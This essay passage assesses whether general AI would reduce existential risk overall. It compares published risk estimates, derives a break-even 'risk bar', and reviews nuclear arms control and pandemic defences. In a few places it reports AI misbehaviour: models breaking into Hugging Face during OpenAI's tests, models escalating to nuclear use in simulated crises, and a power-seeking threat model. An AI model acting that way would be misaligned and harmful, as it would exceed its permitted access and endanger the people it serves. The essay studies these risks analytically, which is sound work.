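The philosopher Toby Ord published personal estimates of the existential risk from a wide range of causes in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months without changing each other's views much.

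The table gives Ord's figures and the tournament medians. "Domain experts" means specialists in the relevant risk, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Domain experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
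| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| Other human-made risks | 2% | – | – |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | – | – |
| All causes | about 17% | 1% | 6% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The tournament's organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, whereas Ord also counts a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny. That difference probably matters most for AI, which might take control of the future without killing everyone. Some expert samples were also tiny. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, notes that only seven biology experts answered the final survey on extinction from pathogens, and the nuclear figure comes from 13 people.

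Ord's figures for risks other than AI add up to about 9%. Nuclear war and climate change, the two dangers people mention most often when they defend general AI, contribute only 0.2 percentage points of that. A nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people, but Ord knew of no scientifically established way that one fought with current arsenals could kill everyone. Most of the 9% comes from engineered pandemics, dangers nobody has thought of yet, and a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian governments.

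Toby Ord revisited the main risks in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenarios and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw a mixed picture for pandemics, because scientists had produced several covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. None of his heavily rounded risk estimates had changed very much.

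Nuclear war looks much more important if we count disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the median superforecaster gives a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe on that scale by 2100, and the median nuclear expert 8%. For AI, the medians were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. For all causes together, they were 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. There is therefore more risk for general AI to reduce if the main goal is to prevent terrible wars rather than extinction.

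### How dangerous is AI by comparison?

In 2023, a large survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, included a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered the broadest version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

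Some people try to do better by breaking the question into steps. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and acts, an 80% chance that there are then strong incentives to build it, a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones seek power in very damaging ways. Multiplying these gives about 14%. After allowing for the chance that people regain control, he arrives at roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe. The steps make it easier to see where a critic disagrees, but each number is still a judgement.

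In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine out of ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. That agreement is probably worth little as independent evidence, because the models learned from many of the same human writings.

Most of these figures also include the possibility that nobody builds general AI. A developer deciding whether to build it needs to know the risk if it does get built, which is higher. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that general AI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, according to Hadshar. (The starting figures differ slightly from the table because not everyone answered the later survey.)

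The same distinction appears in more recent estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related disaster killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The median for a disaster of that size from any cause was 15% if progress is rapid.

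### The risk bar

These figures let us calculate a risk bar, the highest AI risk at which building general AI still lowers total risk compared with the best alternative.

Let *r* be the risk from everything except AI. General AI would remove a share *e* of that risk but add a risk *a* of its own. The best alternative would remove a share *s* and add no risk. The earlier examples added risks together, which is close enough when they are small. It is more exact to multiply the chances of surviving each danger, assuming the dangers are independent, because humanity has to survive all of them. Elga et al. (2025) use the same kind of product in experiments on how people divide a budget between possible disasters.

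With the alternative, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − (1 − *s*)*r*. With general AI, humanity has to survive both the AI and whatever other risk is left, so the chance is (1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *e*)*r*). The second is larger only if

*a* < (*e* − *s*)*r* / (1 − (1 − *e*)*r*)

and the right-hand side is the risk bar.

This example uses Ord's 9% for *r* and generously assumes that general AI would remove 90% of it. With no alternative, *s* is 0 and the bar is 0.081 / 0.991, or 8.2%. If an alternative would remove half the risk, the bar falls to 0.036 / 0.991, or 3.6%. Ord's figure for AI risk is 10%, so general AI fails both tests. Building it would leave a total risk of about 10.8%, compared with 9% if nobody did anything and 4.5% with the alternative.

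A defender could propose using general AI alongside the alternative instead of in its place. If general AI then removed 90% of the remaining 4.5% risk, the bar would be 4.1%, slightly more lenient but still far below 10%.

The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates, still assuming that general AI removes 90% of other risk. For the tournament, *r* is the total for all causes minus the figure for AI. This is approximate because forecasters estimated the total separately, and the medians for individual causes may not add up to the median total. For the 2026 panel, *r* is the 15% for all causes minus the 10% for AI.

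| Estimates | Other risk | AI risk | Bar with no alternative | Bar if an alternative removes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 9% | 10% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.62% | 0.38% | 0.56% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, over 10% die | 6.9% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Domain experts, extinction | 3% | 3% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Domain experts, over 10% die | 8% | 12% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
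| 2026 expert panel, over 10% die | 5% | 10% | 4.5% | 2.0% |

General AI does best on the superforecasters' figures. Their 0.38% risk of extinction is below the limit for proportionality but above the limit for necessity, so general AI passes the first test and fails the second. For disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity, it passes both. But these figures allow for the possibility that nobody builds general AI. If we use the superforecasters' 1% risk of extinction once general AI exists, it fails both tests. They gave no such figure for the smaller disasters, but if that risk rose in the same proportion, it would be over 9%, and general AI would fail there too.

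General AI can't remove more than all of the other risk, so even if it were perfectly effective and had no competitor, the bar would equal *r*. Anyone who thinks AI is a bigger existential risk than everything else combined therefore can't justify building it by pointing to the other existential risks. Ord's estimates put him in that position by a narrow margin, and those of forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put them there by a much wider one. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, in September 2023 the forecasters gave AI a 3.39% chance of killing nearly everyone by 2100, and gave biotechnology, nuclear war, nanotechnology and other listed risks less than 0.3% combined.

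The bar is also only the break-even point. If we give extra weight *w* to the harm that developers impose, we have to divide the bar by *w*. With the trolley standard's weight of about 5, Ord's two bars fall to 1.6% and 0.7%. Under Bostrom's surgery model, they don't change.

### Would general AI remove most of the other risk?

The 90% figure is an assumption, and it is doubtful because some of the causes overlap. Ord expects language models to help more people learn to engineer and release dangerous pathogens, unless developers remove those abilities. General AI might also help scientists make vaccines. If these effects cancel out, leaving the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3%, and general AI removes 90% of the other risks, it would remove only 57% of Ord's 9%. The bar would then be 5.3% with no alternative, and 0.6% with an alternative that removes half the risk.

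The overlap also makes the risks harder to add up. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, the deaths could count toward AI risk or biological risk, but should not count toward both. Williams suggests that some of the biology experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen, in which case part of their estimate is AI risk. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others expected the main non-AI dangers to remain separate.

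The panel's forecasts offer weak evidence that experts don't expect general AI to reduce other catastrophic risks by anything like 90%. In the rapid scenario, causes other than AI account for about 5 percentage points of risk. The figure is about the same in the slow scenario, where AI's own risk was 2% and the median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which implies a total of around 7%. If experts expected general AI to remove most other risk, the figure for rapid progress should be much lower. The evidence is weak because the medians come from different questions, general AI might still arrive after 2030 in the slow scenario, and some nuclear or biological disasters would count as AI-related in a world full of AI.

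A defender's best reply is that a very capable general system might deal with unforeseen dangers when they appear, whereas it is hard to write a treaty or develop a vaccine against something unknown. On Ord's figures, if targeted measures completely eliminated engineered and natural pandemics, nuclear war, environmental damage and every natural hazard, they would remove only about 41% of the non-AI risk. The rest is unforeseen risk and the mixed group of other human-made risks. An alternative that removes half the non-AI risk therefore has to include something broader. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests better decision-making in institutions and more research on which problems matter most, but nobody knows how much risk these would remove.

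However, general AI might not reduce unforeseen risk, since the burst of new technology that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from it could create more. If general AI left unforeseen risk and the risk from engineered pandemics unchanged, and removed 90% of the remaining risk, the bar would be only 2.2%, even if there were no alternative to general AI.

In the formula, *r* should also be the risk in a world without general AI or its alternatives, but the tournament forecasts don't quite measure that. Participants gave their overall expectations, which included whatever policies they thought governments would adopt. A forecaster who expects AI to prevent nuclear wars would already have given a lower figure for nuclear risk, and one who expects good vaccines would have given a lower figure for pandemics.

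### How far to trust the numbers

Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, but the uncertainty seems larger than that. His estimate for engineered pandemics is about 330 times the superforecasters', and only a small part of that gap can come from the different definitions. On AI, estimates from the tournament's experts and superforecasters ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, leaving out seven people, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

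The question's wording can also change the answer enormously. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. This result is reported in a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, where an employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could move a forecast from one side of the risk bar to the other.

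Past events offer only limited help in estimating the risks. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but would reveal very little about the future systems that people worry about. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts. If that is right, it weakens the case of a defender who needs the numbers to show that the benefits are larger than the risks, and of a critic who claims to have shown that they are smaller.

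We also can't choose between risk estimates simply by trusting the more accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares early predictions with what happened. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This is a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, which partly reflected doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive in time. But over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

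The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about existential risk.

When the risks are small, the bar is roughly (*e* − *s*) times *r*, so the verdict depends mainly on the ratio of AI risk to other risk. If every estimate were ten times too high, the bar and AI's risk would both fall about tenfold, leaving the comparison almost unchanged. The assumption that the estimates err together has some support, because the tournament's participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for nuclear war and pandemics.

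Critics who want to change the verdict therefore have to show that some estimates are more exaggerated than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the AI estimate in particular. The usual argument for high AI risk is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems will seek it. Thorstad replies that money is useful to him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. A high risk of catastrophe requires AI systems to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it, and he thinks the leading arguments do not show that they would. Many examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal involve very simple systems. When he asked a language model whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

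Thorstad is right that a useful goal need not become an overriding one. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act, and much newer models can still pursue a task in ways their makers did not want, as some did when they broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. His argument therefore removes one reason for a high estimate of the risk, but it does not show that the risk is low.

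*Critical review of The Precipice* argues that Ord greatly overestimates the risk from both AI and engineered pandemics. Suppose both figures are ten times too high and Ord's others are correct. AI's risk would be 1% and other risk about 6%, so the bar would be 5.4% with no alternative and 2.4% with one that removes half the other risk. General AI would pass both tests, even with *w* at 2. But almost nine tenths of that 6% would come from unforeseen risks and the mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias, for which there is even less evidence than for AI. If those figures were also ten times too high, other risk would be about 1.2%, and the bars would fall to about 1.1% and 0.5%. General AI would then be barely proportionate, and unnecessary if the alternative existed.

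## Is advanced AI needed to lower the risk of nuclear war?

Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would help countries avoid war. Nuclear war adds little to most estimates of extinction risk, but it could kill hundreds of millions of people. Governments have spent decades trying to prevent it without AI, and their record is a baseline for judging what AI might add.

### Four ways a nuclear war could start

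A government could launch a nuclear attack deliberately, perhaps to destroy a rival's weapons before the rival can use them. A conventional war could escalate until the losing side used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. A government could mistake a false alarm for an attack and retaliate. Somebody could also launch a weapon without orders, or a fault could set one off.

| Route | Measures that need no AI | What AI might add |
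|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Submarines and mobile missiles that would survive to strike back; limits on warheads | Checking that rivals respect the limits |
| Escalation | Preventing or ending the conventional war; direct lines between leaders | Predicting how a rival will react |
| False alarm | Several independent sensors; more time to decide; direct lines between leaders | Telling real attacks from harmless signals |
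| Unauthorised or accidental launch | Locks, codes and two-person rules; safety reviews | Finding faults in control systems |

A country can install locks and review its own procedures alone. Limits on warheads and direct lines between leaders require rivals to cooperate.

### What arms control did and did not do

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from a peak of roughly 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow for the large cuts since the end of the Cold War. Better relations probably contributed too, since they made the treaties possible.

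New START, which the two countries negotiated in 2010, was the last of these treaties. It capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550. The countries exchanged data on their forces twice a year, and the treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, from the news outlet SAN. The system depended on each government letting foreign inspectors into its bases and did not need AI.

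RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) notes that the treaty did not limit the roughly 3,500 warheads held in reserve. China was never a party, and its arsenal could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2035. A smaller arsenal also does not prevent false alarms, and 1,550 warheads are enough to destroy any country. At its best, arms control offers predictability and a way to avoid dangerous and costly build-ups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

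### How New START ended

The treaty was in trouble from the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline. *The Aftermath* also reports that budget cuts have left American agencies less able to carry out a new agreement.

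New START expired on 5 February 2026, and that day Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), the United States and Russia had no legally binding limits on their nuclear arsenals and no active negotiations for the first time in decades.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won, but they set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that China would stop its build-up only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate,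 which may be a hopeful sign. But the five main nuclear powers have held formal talks since 2010 without tangible results, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of a renewed dialogue on arms control, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported.

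A cleverer way of counting missiles would not have removed any of these obstacles.

### How much the known measures might help

The largest survey of nuclear experts so far suggests that fairly modest measures could reduce the risk a lot. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

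They then asked how much six policies would cut that risk. One was a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Another was "failsafe reviews", in which each of those states would search its systems for ways it might launch by mistake. The others were an assessment of the risks from AI, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, a treaty to stop making fissile material (the explosive material in a bomb), and an end to the American president's power to order a launch alone. The table gives the median answers.

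| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Test-ban treaty ratified | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Fissile material treaty signed | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
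| President's sole authority ended | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| All six | 50% | 42% | – | – |

If the six reductions the experts estimated were independent, together they would lower the risk by about 65%, so the experts presumably expected some overlap. None of the policies requires advanced AI. The experts also thought assessing AI's risks would be about as useful as the failsafe reviews, which suggests that many of them already saw AI as a source of nuclear danger.

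These are informed guesses, and the middle half of the experts' answers for the whole package ranged from a 31% to an 80% cut. Forecasts of the risk itself vary even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

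Forecasters and experts also disagree about which route to war matters most. Forecasters in a 2022 project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, thought nuclear escalation was most likely to begin with an accident or a false alarm. But when Williams and colleagues asked about an accidental detonation by 2030, the median expert would not have changed their forecast of a catastrophe, and some participants would have lowered it because the shock might prompt reform. Experts worried much more about conventional wars. Fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple their forecast, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, to which they gave a 25% chance by 2030, would more than double it. If they are right, most of the danger comes from political conflicts that might lead to war, so better warning systems and safer controls would leave most of it in place.

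### What AI could add

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) criticizes racing to build general AI but lists several ways such AI might promote peace, including by helping to monitor treaties. AI could search satellite images for new missile silos, for example, or compare a country's declarations with sensor data. These are specific recognition tasks, so narrow AI should be able to do most of them. But no AI can see inside a closed bunker, so counting the warheads stored there would still require access.

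Narrow AI could also help with early warning, by comparing radar and satellite signals. But real attacks are so rare that even a very good system's alarms would mostly be false. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a real attack in any year, and the system raises a false alarm once every 30 years. About 97% of its alarms would be false. A more general system might notice that an attack made no political sense, but so might a human officer, and nobody can test either on real nuclear attacks.

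The best argument for using general rather than narrow AI is that it could help governments avoid misjudging each other. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that most crises escalate because governments misread each other. Unlike a narrow system built to identify targets, general AI could work out how sanctions might damage an economy, how a blockade would affect a country's internal politics, and how a rival would interpret both. If rival governments ran separate systems but agreed on how to test them and what to assume, their forecasts might converge, which would make a war that neither wanted less likely.

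This benefit needs general AI with very little autonomy, because Kreps wants AI to advise leaders, not control weapons. It also needs governments to be fairly open, and she admits that a state that reveals its systems could be at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own. A government that is bluffing also does not want its rival to predict its behaviour accurately, so some misjudgements would remain even with excellent forecasting.

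Kreps also argues for speed because she thinks the most dangerous period is the one before general AI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do. In her view, a quick and visible transition would be safer than a slow and secretive one. This could be right if the transition were visible. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. Competition probably also makes them more secretive.

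Rendall and colleagues mention, without working it out, the possibility that general AI might also help countries make promises they could not easily break. For instance, two rivals might let a system they both trusted release payments or restore sanctions automatically, depending on whether each had dismantled its missiles. A simple program could carry out such a deal if the terms were clear. General AI would be more useful if the terms needed interpretation, but both governments would then have to trust its judgement. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would also create opportunities for coercion. If no human can call off a threatened retaliation, the threat is more credible but also more dangerous.

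### How AI could make nuclear war likelier

Faster military technology could leave leaders with less time to think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis running ten times as fast. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

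Governments short of time might let AI make launch decisions. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised in some form to keep humans in control. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that every state would keep such a promise, especially a weak state that was losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision.

AI might also undermine deterrence, which works because an attacker cannot destroy all of a rival's weapons in one strike. Submarines hide at sea and mobile launchers move around on land. If AI could find them all, or run a missile defence that let nothing through, a country might think it could attack safely. Tracking submarines requires only narrow AI, so avoiding general AI would not remove this danger.

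James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, thinks even very advanced AI is unlikely to make such an attack safe. The attacker could not test the whole operation in advance, and could lose several cities if it made one mistake. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect important systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a weapon. Most participants in the 2024 survey did not seem very worried either, since learning that submarines would become easier to detect did not change the median forecast. AI might even help some weapons survive an attack.

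Fearon's argument about what AI could do is persuasive, but leaders' fears about AI might still start a war. Outsiders cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead, and each might expect to win a war. Rendall and colleagues worry particularly that a country might attack a rival because it expected superintelligence to give that rival a permanent advantage. They also give good reasons to doubt this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computer research. But Washington risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The United States and China also already care intensely about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

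Mazarr suggests in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the two countries rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. This would reduce much of the danger, but it would require the kind of agreement that has proved hard to reach on warheads.

### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how existing models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models in each game assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

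At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a model threatened or took nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all of them, but when there was a time limit, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less willingness to use nuclear weapons. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to every model five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. But they chose either to threaten or to use them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

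Part of the gap between 2% and 95% exists because Payne's models had many chances to use nuclear weapons. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably reflects the design, which set models against aggressive opponents in contests that one side had to win. In some scenarios, models were told that their opportunity might not come again. Neither study shows what would happen if a human leader took advice from such a system. Developers have also released more capable models since then.

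The studies are evidence against relying on models like these for the shared forecasts Kreps has in mind. Payne's models often misjudged each other, and GPT-5.2 in particular kept predicting restraint from opponents who then escalated. Jensen and colleagues found that models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different strategies, and the study had no human answers for comparison. But two governments that consulted the same model could easily get different advice.

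### Would AI make agreement likelier?

The technology for a crisis network already exists, inspectors know how to check missiles, and governments can review their own launch systems without anyone's permission. The test-ban treaty needs ratification. What these measures mostly lack is political will, so general AI is necessary for them only if it would make governments more willing to act. (Whether a measure that governments refuse to adopt counts as an alternative at all is a separate dispute.)

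A defender of advanced AI could argue that governments have had decades to adopt these measures, and that a system that understood every side's interests might find a bargain diplomats had missed. Rapid economic growth from AI might also leave countries with less to fight over. Both are possible, but the evidence so far is thin. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers to some arms-control questions and suggest their own. All 14 suggested answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions, as diplomats have for years.

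AI would also have to bring rivals together more than competition over AI drove them apart. Suppose that the six measures would halve a 5% risk of nuclear catastrophe, and that general AI would raise the chance of governments adopting all of them from 10% to 30%. The expected risk would fall from 4.75% to 4.25%. But if the race to build general AI increased the underlying risk by 12%, the whole gain would disappear. On the experts' figures, raising the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan from 25% to about 32% would be enough to do that. (This treats their forecasts as statements about cause and effect, which Williams and colleagues warn against, so it is only a rough indication.)

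There are also safer ways to make agreement more likely. The same experts thought that giving a non-profit $500 million to promote the crisis network would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%, and that spending the same amount on failsafe reviews would raise their chance from 15% to 30%. Anyone who wants to build general AI for the sake of nuclear peace should explain why it would help more than this spending.

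## Can targeted defences lower the risk of pandemics without general AI?

Targeted measures look more promising against pandemics than against nuclear war, because a country can adopt most of them without a rival's agreement. They also matter more to the argument about existential risk, because engineered pandemics make up 3.3 of the roughly 9 percentage points of non-AI risk in Toby Ord's estimates. If public-health engineering could remove most of that pandemic risk, there would be much less risk left for general AI to reduce.

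In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects that within about a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people could have the means to start a pandemic. His plan is to delay their access to dangerous pathogens, detect any outbreak early, and defend people by preventing infection instead of relying on treatment. The minimum aim is to keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going even if the disease kills most of the people it infects, so that society has time to eliminate the virus.

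### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of an industry group that voluntarily runs both checks supplied about 80% of the world market in 2022. Esvelt estimates that secure screening of every order would cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Nobody has measured this, and Esvelt has a stake in screening because he co-founded a foundation that develops software for it. But the software is meant to be free to suppliers, so even a much smaller reduction would come at little cost.

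On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of DNA orders, previously voluntary, mandatory for some buyers. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use software tested by NIST, the government's standards agency. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. A whole institution can lose its funding for a violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

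The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, though two bills in Congress could. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other worries from biosecurity researchers, including that the policy leaves out machines already in use and that NIST may not get enough money to enforce it. Other countries would need their own rules, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep American customers, so screening could spread without a treaty.

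In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even perfect screening would not prevent a natural pandemic, or the escape of a virus from a laboratory authorised to hold it.

### Finding an outbreak nobody is looking for

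Most medical tests find only the pathogen they are designed for. The alternative is to sequence all the genetic material in sewage, for example from airports and arriving flights, and look for fragments that are becoming exponentially more common. This could reveal a disease that doctors have never seen, including one that spreads unnoticed for years, as HIV did.

Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow fast. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found three weeks sooner is 128 times smaller (2⁷). Esvelt thought the United States could monitor all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network covering the world's main airports might cost only tens of millions.

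One monitoring site cannot detect a new pathogen until a fair number of people are shedding it, so sites have to share their data. Once they detect one, more sensitive tests for that pathogen can map how far it has spread. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, now runs a detection programme that began as the Nucleic Acid Observatory, his name for this kind of system. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026) still described the US biosecurity system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

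An alarm also protects nobody unless somebody acts on it, which most of China's live bird markets did not do during the H7N9 outbreak.

### Cleaning indoor air

People might ignore an alarm, but clean air protects them even if they do. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and passengers ran a considerably lower risk of catching covid than people in other indoor places. Bringing an ordinary building up to that standard is expensive and often noisy. Portable purifiers are simpler, but even in nursing homes they prevent flu and covid only if staff use them properly, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*

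Ultraviolet light can kill pathogens in the air without a filter. Ordinary germicidal lamps harm skin and eyes, so engineers point them at the space above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, between about 200 and 230 nanometres. Proteins in the outermost layer of skin and in the eye's tear film absorb it before it reaches living cells, so far-ultraviolet lamps could shine directly on an occupied room.

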